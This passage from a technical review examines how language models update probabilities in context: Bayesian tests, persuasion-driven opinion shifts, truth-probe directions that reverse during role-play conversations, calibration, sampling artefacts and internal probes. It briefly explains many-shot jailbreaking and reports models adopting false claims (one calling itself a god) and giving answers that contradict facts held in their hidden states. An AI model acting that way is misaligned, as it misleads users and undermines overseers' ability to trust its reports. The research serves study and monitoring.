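Without steering, this is (6/1.5)² = 16 examples, and with steering it is (3/1.5)² = 4. Without steering, the first four examples raise the probability by only about five percentage points, while the next twelve raise it by 45. A model can therefore seem unaffected by a conversation and then change quickly, even though the evidence has been building up steadily. Many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour until the model produces it too, shows the same pattern.

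To test the formula, the researchers fitted its four constants at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas, and the predicted and measured crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. The formula fit Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B about as well overall, although Llama-3.1-70B needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The formula also worked when Llama-3.1-8B had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, with a correlation of 0.96.

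A formula with four adjustable constants can fit many S-shaped curves, so the high correlations alone are weak evidence of Bayesian inference. The finding that the effects of examples and steering add up is more informative, because they could easily have interacted. But it holds only for moderate steering. When the researchers steered too strongly, the answers fell back to chance, even after many examples. They also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so a single conversation may be less predictable.

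The constant α gives later examples less weight than earlier ones. A reader who treated the examples as independent would weight them all equally and, with the values above, would reach the crossover after four examples instead of 16. The researchers added the discount because earlier work had found that extra examples have less and less effect. It might be sensible if the examples repeat each other, but it also makes the Bayesian description easier to fit.

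### Is the updating properly Bayesian?

Under Bayesian reasoning, a reader who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. New evidence may move their estimate up or down, but the average change they expect should be zero. This prediction, called the martingale property, needs no fitted constants.

Suppose someone flips a coin whose bias could be anything, and gets three heads in four flips. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is 2/3 again.

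Researchers can test a language model by letting it generate further flips and add them to its own context. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so the model's predictions shouldn't drift on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains why this matters using the example of a drug trial, where a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model's predictions drift, its estimate of the drug's effect will depend on how many results it has already generated.

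The researchers tested models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 era, along with Llama 2 and Mistral. After 50 real coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers concluded that these models do not learn from context in a Bayesian way.

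That conclusion is limited because the test assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. A perfect predictor of Mess3, the artificial source described earlier, would fail the test. After an A, another A is more likely than usual, but this effect fades for later tokens because the source may change state. The failures rule out a Bayesian predictor that assumes one unchanging coin, but not one that allows for change, as Llama seemed to do in the number-sequence experiment. Order matters even more in conversation, where a "no" after a question means something different from a "no" before it.

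In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models aren't exactly Bayesian, since shuffling the same examples changes their predictions. They measured how much higher a model's surprisal is than an ideal Bayesian predictor's. After 256 random symbols, the surprisal of Qwen2.5-14B's slightly smoothed predictions was 0.011 bits per symbol higher when there were two possible symbols and 0.022 bits higher when there were four. For comparison, a fair coin flip has a surprisal of one bit.

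The results for short sequences are better evidence, because after 256 symbols a program that just counted them would also do well. On short sequences, the models' predictions were clearly closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies, which give a symbol zero probability until it has appeared.

In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the context. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the context began with answers that the model had given separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. The early drift does show that a model's earlier answers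 can change its later ones, even though the earlier answers add no outside evidence.

### Opinions that shift

The same can happen to the opinions that a model states. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, gave them a long task and then asked again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own research online. The table shows how often the stated opinion changed:

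| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 14% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27% | 11% |

These figures don't apply to opinions in general, because the researchers used questions on which different models often disagree for debate and persuasion, and survey questions about politics for reading and research. A model may also change its answer by chance when asked twice. A change of opinion isn't always a fault, since some of the arguments may have been good.

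The reading task suggests that argument isn't the whole explanation. For a selection of conservative texts and political questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 90% of the time. The researchers then blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, and the figure stayed between 83% and 90%. The general tone of the text may have mattered more than its specific statements about the topic.

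The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied an opinion, such as choosing a vegan restaurant. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its stated opinions (40% compared with 25%), while GPT-5's actions changed less often than its stated opinions (41% compared with 55%). In longer persuasion attempts, stated opinions mostly changed early, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. These differences make it hard to explain a model's statements and actions with a single underlying opinion.

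Geng and colleagues measured only what the models wrote and did. A model could change its answers while its hidden states separated true statements from false ones as before.

### A direction that flips

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained Google model. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a linear probe on the hidden states at the answer token to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe defines a direction in the hidden states that they call "factuality".

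To measure how well the direction separates the answers, they add up the differences between the probe's scores:

margin = Σ [score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer]

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question about sound adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 5. A negative margin means that, overall, incorrect answers score higher than correct ones along the direction.

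In a preliminary test, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of wrong answers. The margin for new questions became negative, and so did the margin for a similar "ethics" direction. The probe may have been detecting the answer that the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the correct one, rather than factuality. They therefore trained a new probe on both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to identify the correct answer in either case.

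They then inserted two conversations into the context as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Even with the improved probe, the margin for questions about the topic of each conversation became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern:

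| Correct answers to questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the result for questions like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), because the correct answer to those is open to dispute. The stable result for general facts also matters, because a probe that had simply stopped working in long contexts should have failed on those questions too.

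The reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the probe worked. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for the researchers to test it on the conversations.

### Playing a role

The conversation may have changed the model's own credence, so that it came to treat the claims about chakras as true. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was more likely playing a role. The direction would then reflect what the current speaker would say is true, which is closer to an attributed belief.

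Several further experiments support this. In one, the context contained an argument between two chatbots, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as the model alternated between the two roles. A lasting change in credence would be unlikely to reverse with every message.

Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. When the assistant had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about that civilisation hardly changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. This fits the role-playing account, since an author who writes about people living in the sun isn't claiming that they exist.

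The margin also partly recovered, but stayed negative, after one more exchange in which the user said that the chakras conversation had been an evaluation and the assistant criticised its earlier replies. The margin for general facts unexpectedly fell after the same exchange.

The margin flipped in much the same way whether the researchers replayed the scripted consciousness conversation or held it with Gemma directly, so it made little difference whether Gemma had written the replies itself. This is expected, because a transformer computes its hidden states from the tokens in its context, and the same tokens produce the same states whoever wrote them. The assistant's earlier messages are evidence about what sort of assistant is speaking, like the example answers in the persona experiments. The role-playing account is therefore compatible with the log-odds formula if the model is updating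 its estimate of which character it is playing.

The evidence for role-playing is indirect. The researchers used only a few conversations and didn't trace the mechanism. They also measured the hidden states after adding a question and an answer, and adding these may have changed the role the model was playing. Because the answer was already in the context, the measurements can't show whether the direction helps produce it.

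The meaning of a direction can depend on where in a conversation researchers measure it. A truth probe trained on short prompts could classify false claims about chakras as true when the model is generating them. Steering can be unreliable for the same reason. The researchers found another direction, at the token before the answer, and steering along it made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, it made "No" more likely, but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely.

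Retesting a probe mid-conversation would help only if the test covered the topic under discussion. A test based on general facts would have found almost nothing wrong, because the probe still ranked those answers correctly.

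## When do probabilities mislead because of how they are produced?

A model's probabilities depend on the software's settings, the wording of the candidate answers, the way the vocabulary splits words and the model's training, as well as on what the model has inferred from the context. Some of these influences only make a model look more or less certain, but others can change which answer gets the highest probability.

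### Calibration for tokens and for answers

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with how often its predictions come true. Imagine two models that each answer 400 questions:

| Probability the model gave its answer | Questions | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 90% | 60% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between probability and accuracy, weighted by the number of questions. It is 0 for model A and (100 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.3) / 400, or 0.225, for model B.

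A model can be well calibrated without using the context. In Trott and colleagues' false-belief stories, the object's original location is the right answer half the time. A model that gave that location a probability of 0.5 in every story would be perfectly calibrated, even if it ignored what the character saw.

Base models are usually well calibrated about the next token, but the same answer can begin with different tokens. A model asked for the capital of France might output "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of its first token doesn't measure its confidence in the answer.

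In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured calibration over meanings. They collected 50 replies to each question, grouped the replies that gave the same answer, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence. In more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence.

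Nobody trained the models to do this, so the researchers propose an explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict its training text better by lowering the probability of every wording of its most common answer to those questions, and pre-training should make such an easy improvement. But the model can only make that change if it can estimate, before its first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The theory therefore predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, because it can't yet estimate which answer the reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned through school maths problems were indeed poorly calibrated. They were *under*confident, since their most common answer was almost always right but many of the 50 replies gave a different one.

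### Temperature

When a model writes text, the software usually divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With the invented logits for "New Orleans is in" (5, 3 and 0), this gives:

| T | Louisiana | Texas | banana | Log-odds, Louisiana against Texas (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.00004 | 5.77 |
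| 1 | 0.876 | 0.119 | 0.006 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 | 1.44 |

A temperature of T divides the log-odds between two tokens by T, which changes their size but not their sign. Researchers who have the logits can use a temperature of 1, but those who estimate probabilities by counting a chatbot's replies get results that depend on both the model and the temperature setting.

Software often also removes unlikely tokens before it picks one. Ansari (2026) measured the effect in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* by asking models for a random integer and calculating the exact probability of every possible answer. At a temperature of 1, removing the least likely tokens, which together held about 5% of the probability, typically moved only 3.5% of the probability between integers. Rounding caused problems less often, but the consequences were larger. When two computers with different number formats ran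 the same models and always picked the most probable token, their answers differed in 8 of 125 cases. The sign of the log-odds is therefore unreliable when they are very close to zero.

### One meaning, many wordings

A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, not just the options in a multiple-choice question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates how this can mislead with a question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which expresses the right idea but is not an option, and leave "whirlpool bath" with less than "puddle".

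We can think of the probability of a string as two factors multiplied together:

P(string) = P(meaning) × share of that meaning expressed by this string

"Whirlpool bath" has a tiny share because people rarely call a bath that. If the share is about the same in every context, dividing by the string's probability in a neutral context cancels it. Holtzman and colleagues used a short phrase such as "the answer is:" as the neutral context. With invented numbers:

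| Answer | Probability after the question | Probability after the neutral phrase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 200 |
| puddle | 0.0006 | 0.00002 | 30 |

"Puddle" has a higher raw probability than "whirlpool bath", but the question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times more likely than usual and "puddle" only 30 times more likely. Comparing the logarithms of these two increases gives the log-odds contrast used for the wine story, except that a neutral phrase replaces the story's second version.

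The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61% to 66.7% on questions like this one and from 33.2% to 58% on a set of science questions. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on some easier science questions, perhaps because the right answers were often stock phrases that are probable in any context.

Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition altogether. They measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each cause, rather than how probable "it was 3 AM" and "it was crowded" were after "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same string for every candidate, so wordings no longer compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" had lowered the log probability of the answer from about −16 to −20, but that of "the bar closed" stayed at about −12 with either time.

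The researchers conclude that competition between wordings was the main reason raw probabilities did worse than corrected ones. The accuracy figures don't clearly support this. Raw and corrected probabilities had to give the same accuracy in the reversed test, because the correction there divides every candidate's probability by the same number. The largest model's raw accuracy didn't improve when the competition was removed (83.6%, against 85.2% before), although the reversed sentences may have been less natural.

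*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition can't change the chosen answer if the total probability of strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If "garage" has 0.6 and "fridge" has 0.3, "garage" would still be chosen even if the remaining 0.1 all belonged to synonyms of "fridge".

### Favourite labels and frequent words

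Some answers attract probability whatever the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and measured which label it predicted for a new one. They found three biases:

- **Frequent labels.** The model preferred whichever label most of the examples had.
- **Recent labels.** It preferred the labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.
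- **Common words.** When the labels were topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both were equally common in the test.

These biases can hide an ability or create the appearance of one. Changing the order of four examples in the prompt moved the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

Zhao and colleagues corrected the label probabilities by first replacing the review with "N/A", which contains no evidence either way. With one prompt, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" 61.8%, so the prompt alone favoured that label. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 55% for "Positive" and 45% for "Negative". The ratios are 0.55 / 0.618, or 0.89, and 0.45 / 0.382, or 1.18, so the corrected answer is "Negative". Zhao and colleagues call this calibration, but it only offsets the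 prompt's bias. It doesn't make the probabilities match how often the answers are right, which is what calibration means in statistics.

### Answers of several tokens

Suppose David might have left the wine in the shed or in the summer house, and a model gives these invented probabilities:

- The next token is "shed" with a probability of 0.3, "summer" with 0.4 and "attic" with 0.3.
- After "summer", the next token is "house" with a probability of 0.7 and "kitchen" with 0.3.

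If we compare only the first tokens, the summer house is ahead, 0.4 to 0.3. But its second token has a probability of 0.7, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28, slightly below the shed's 0.3. Researchers therefore add up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Averaging them instead, which is common when answers differ in length, would put the summer house ahead again, at −0.92 bits per token against −1.74.

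Temperature can also reverse this comparison, because the software applies it separately at each token. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "shed" falls to 0.26 and that of "summer house" rises to 0.47 × 0.84, or 0.40. The rule that temperature preserves the sign therefore holds only for candidates that are single tokens in the same position.

Other details of tokenisation can also make probabilities misleading. "1" is the beginning of "17", so Ansari had to multiply each number's probability by the probability that the model stopped there. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, so a researcher who checks only one may miss most of the word's probability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that whether the space was part of the answer letter's token changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed which models ranked highest, according to *Scoring the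 Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### When the first token isn't the answer

Many tests of post-trained models ask a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. But the model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. It may also begin with a letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025).

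*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) measured how often the most probable letter matched the model's written answer. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but not all. On factual questions, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for the smallest model, and scoring the most probable letter understated its accuracy, giving 34.9% instead of the 41% measured from its written answers. The prompt could also distort the letter probabilities. When it included a sample question with the reply "Answer: C", the largest model's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

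Newer models still have the problem in some settings. Guo and colleagues showed models a short note and a reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They asked how many of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly, and allowed only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, the most probable next token for a Qwen3 model was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question before making the forecast. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a thousand trillion.

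This failure is easy to overlook because researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to one, which makes even these tiny probabilities look like an ordinary forecast. For three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at picking out the questions that a reader model got right, with an average score of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the permitted numbers typically held more than half the probability in all nine models tested, and the Qwen3 score rose to 0.62. This change made the measurement meaningful, but the models were still not good at the task, since their forecasts were slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%.

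A tiny total probability on the answer options is a warning sign, but comparing the options can still be useful. When the researchers used software to ask a model whether its own answer to a trivia question was true, "True" and "False" together typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability. The ratio of their probabilities still identified correct answers well, with a score of 0.86.

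The wine story mostly avoids this problem when the model completes the sentence, because the reply has already begun. A chatbot that receives the same sentence as a message may start with "Based on the story". In that case, the odds of "garage" against "fridge" as its first word have little to do with its answer. Reading the written answer is safer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than answers taken from first-token probabilities when the prompt changed.

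### What post-training does to the numbers

A request for a random number shows the effect of post-training clearly, because nothing in the context favours any answer. Ansari compared how 15 base models and their post-trained versions chose a number from 1 to 30. An ideal model would give each number a probability of 0.033, and some base models came close. In all 15, the probabilities were less uniform after post-training. The most extreme case was Google's Gemma 3 4B, which did not favour 17 as a base model but gave it a probability of 0.9996 after post-training.

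Post-training also changed which number was most probable. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, 0.18, while the post-trained version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and almost never chose 17. Nothing in the prompt implies either number, so near-certainty about a token needn't reflect any evidence.

The same narrowing occurs in ordinary replies. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) converted entropy into an effective number of next tokens, so that an even choice among four tokens counts as four. Post-training cut this number to between a half and a fifth of its previous value overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The number also fell in base models when the researchers supplied a chatbot-style opening to the reply. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model towards standard openings that already led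 to predictable text in the base model.

These sharper probabilities don't necessarily mean that the more likely openings lead to better answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on school maths problems. The post-trained Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995, but it was right about equally often when it was forced to start with one of its less likely tokens. The base model spread its probability more widely, and its less likely openings led to somewhat worse answers.

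Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured accuracy and calibration error on the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The post-trained versions received the questions in their usual chat format:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
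|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Most of the damage came from the training and only a little from the chat format.

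The format also mattered when the researchers asked a model whether a given answer was correct. The probability of "true" was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Calibration was also worse in the assistant's turn, so the extra confidence wasn't justified, even if an assistant's answers are more likely to be right.

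How much post-training harms calibration seems to depend on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The model stayed fairly well calibrated after training on examples of good replies, which still rewards accurate next-token probabilities. Calibration became much worse after training on people's preferences between pairs of replies, because that training doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

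Post-training may change how a model expresses its confidence more than it changes the underlying signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a direction extracted from base models' hidden states could still steer the confidence that their post-trained versions stated. But OLMo 2 13B improved on some false-belief stories after post-training, which suggests that post-training sometimes also changes how a model interprets a text. A sharper distribution alone doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

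### Neurons that adjust confidence

Even in a base model, some of the spread of the next-token distribution comes from components that have little to do with which word comes next. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies *entropy neurons*, a handful of units in the last feed-forward network. These neurons add large vectors to the residual stream, but in directions that barely affect the logits directly through the unembedding. The smallest GPT-2 has about a dozen such directions among its 768 dimensions.

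The neurons work through the rescaling step just before the unembedding. In simplified form, this step divides the final hidden state by its length. Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has length 3 and the rest is zero. After the division, that part has length 1. If an entropy neuron adds 4 in a direction that doesn't affect the logits, the total length becomes 5 (since 3² + 4² = 5²), and the part that affects the logits ends up with length 3/5 instead. Every log-odds value shrinks to 3/5 of its original size, which is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67. The lead of "Louisiana" over "Texas" falls from 2.89 bits to 1.73.

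To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average values. Fixing entropy neurons had much less effect when the rescaling was also held constant, while fixing randomly chosen neurons had about the same effect either way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also found that switching off the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by just over 3%, but had no effect in a version of the model without the rescaling step.

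The effect can be much larger when text repeats itself. On the second pass through a repeated passage, GPT-2 gives one next token a very high probability. When Stolfo and colleagues prevented one entropy neuron from becoming more active during the repetition, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss when its prediction is right but preventing very high loss when it gives a wrong token high probability.

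High entropy can therefore mean that the context leaves many continuations open, or that the model has lowered its confidence in a prediction it has already made. The two often occur together, and entropy alone can't distinguish them. Entropy neurons also do more than adjust confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing them made 2% to 6% of answers in four models switch to copying from the context. They don't explain the overconfidence of post-trained models, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training.

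Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, *token frequency neurons*, which move the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of words. When a model is uncertain, it tends to shift probability towards common words. This shift matters more for log-odds than the first group's effect, because it raises some words relative to others. If one version of a story leaves the model less certain, the more common of the two candidate words may gain for that reason alone. Subtracting one version's log-odds from the other's would not remove this effect, because the preference for the common word differs between the versions.

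### Which conclusions survive

The log-odds contrast is the most reliable measure, but a change in confidence between the two versions can still distort it. In the invented example, the log-odds for "garage" against "fridge" are −2 bits when David is out and −5 when he watches. If entropy neurons shrank the second value to 30% of its size, it would become −1.5, and the contrast would be reversed. Two versions of a short story are unlikely to differ that much in confidence. If the values had been +2 and −5, however, shrinking them could not have reversed the contrast. A contrast is therefore most convincing when the log-odds change sign between the versions.

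| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The log-odds change sign between two matched versions | Yes, if the candidates are single tokens and neither value is close to zero |
| The log-odds are higher in one version but have the same sign in both | Usually, if the model is about equally confident in both versions |
| One answer is more probable than another in a single context | Only after correcting for wording, labels and word frequency |
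| One permitted answer has most of the rescaled probability | Only if the permitted answers held a fair share of the probability to begin with, or the score passes an independent check |
| A larger contrast means that one model tracks beliefs better than another | No, because the models may differ only in how sharp their distributions are |
| A model with a higher raw probability has inferred more from the context | No, for the same reason, and because vocabularies and favourite words also differ |
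| Higher entropy means greater uncertainty about the situation in the text | Not without other evidence |

Researchers can still compare models by counting how often each one gets the sign of the log-odds right, as Trott and colleagues did with 41 models. This count ignores their size, so a uniformly sharper distribution can't inflate it. But a strong preference for one word can lower it, so a model's score is best read together with its contrasts.

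## Can a model represent something its probabilities do not show, and are the probabilities beliefs?

Even an undistorted probability describes only the end of a model's computation. By then the model may have dropped information that its earlier layers held, or produced an answer that conflicts with that information. Researchers check for this by comparing the output with what they can read from the hidden states.

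### Predictions from earlier layers

Normally only the final hidden state goes through the rescaling step and the unembedding. The *logit lens*, a technique from 2020, sends the hidden state of an earlier layer through the same two steps and skips the layers in between:

probabilities at layer n = softmax(unembedding × rescaled hidden state after layer n)

In the earlier two-number example, the unembedding's columns for "Louisiana", "Texas" and "banana" were (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the final hidden state was (2, 1). Suppose that a few layers earlier the hidden state was (−1, 3). Without the rescaling, the lens gives:

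| Layer | Hidden state | Louisiana | Texas | banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | (−1, 3) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Final | (2, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The later layers added (3, −2), which put "Louisiana" ahead. Another model could have reached (2, 1) in an early layer and not changed it afterward, and its output would be the same.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Pythia-160M produce very similar final probabilities but arrive at them differently across their layers. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of words that people had suggested as sentence endings. In GPT-2 these probabilities changed sharply between the last two layers, while in Pythia they rose gradually. The researchers also counted how many of each layer's ten most probable tokens were English words. In GPT-2 most of them were words from the start. Pythia's early layers produced mainly strings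 of brackets and symbols, and the share of words levelled off only around the tenth of 13 layers.

Part of that contrast comes from the lens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into logits, but Pythia uses separate matrices. Its early hidden states may therefore hold useful information in a form that the unembedding matrix decodes poorly. The *tuned lens*, a later version of the method, reduces this problem by applying a correction learned separately for each layer before the unembedding.

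Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used both lenses to revisit a puzzle about reading. Surprisal predicts how long people take over a word, but larger language models had turned out to predict it worse than small ones. The researchers suspected that everyone had been looking at the wrong layer. They took surprisal from every layer of 21 models and measured how much it improved a regression that already included each word's length and frequency. For one collection of stories, the average improvement with the logit lens was:

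| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per word when readers press a button for the next one | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Time to choose the next word from two options (the Maze task) | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

Early layers fitted quick reading best, and late layers fitted the slower Maze task. The tuned lens gave the same pattern. In another set of sentences, however, the late layers fitted button-press times about as well as the middle ones did and better than the first. Testing only the output would not have shown how well the larger models' inner layers matched ordinary reading.

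The lens turns any vector into probabilities, whether or not the model uses that vector as a prediction. No later layer uses these probabilities. They show how far a hidden state already points towards certain words, but reveal little about information that the unembedding ignores.

### Facts that the answer contradicts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used other probes to look for that kind of information. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, they tried to read whole facts from the hidden states of Tulu-2-13B, a post-trained version of Llama 2. Each test text gave two people a country, a job and a favourite food each, so there were six facts to recover.

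Finding the words is the easier half. For every name, country, job and food, the researchers averaged the hidden states that went with it, then compared each token in a new text with these averages. This might yield "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist", but not who is the nurse. For that they relied on an earlier finding that a hidden state is roughly a sum of two parts:

hidden state at "Greg" = part for the name + mark for the first person

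hidden state at "nurse" = part for the job + matching mark

To find the marks, they removed the difference between the two people's marks, so the model could only guess which person was which. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to an attribute, would most raise the probability of the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. The finished probe assigns each job, country and food to the name with the most similar mark.

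The model uses these marks. When the researchers swapped the 50-dimensional part between two names, the model gave each person the other's country. Swapping a random part of the same size did not have this effect.

The researchers built the probes from simple template sentences and then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. They also asked the model about the same facts directly, with and without the instruction "Always answer the opposite" at the start of the prompt. The table shows how often each method got all six facts right:

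| Text | Asking | Probes | Asking, with the instruction | Probes, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

The instruction came before the text, so it could have changed every hidden state the probes read. It ruined the model's answers but barely changed the probes' accuracy. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to answer wrongly about Spanish texts. Its answers then contained none of the right facts, but the overlap between the probes' lists and the true ones fell only from 0.78 to 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1.

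A model's answers can contradict facts that its hidden states still contain. This is less surprising when the model is instructed to give the opposite answer, because it has to work out the right one first. The texts also state every fact outright, and a short program could extract them from the template sentences, which is the problem that Garg's floors are meant to expose. The exchanged marks are better evidence that the model had linked each person to the right facts. But those experiments used ordinary prompts, so they don't show what the model did with the links when it answered wrongly.

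The hidden states were not always right either. When a text gave people jobs that went against gender stereotypes, the model's answers shifted towards the stereotype, and the marks in its hidden states did too, but to a lesser extent.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

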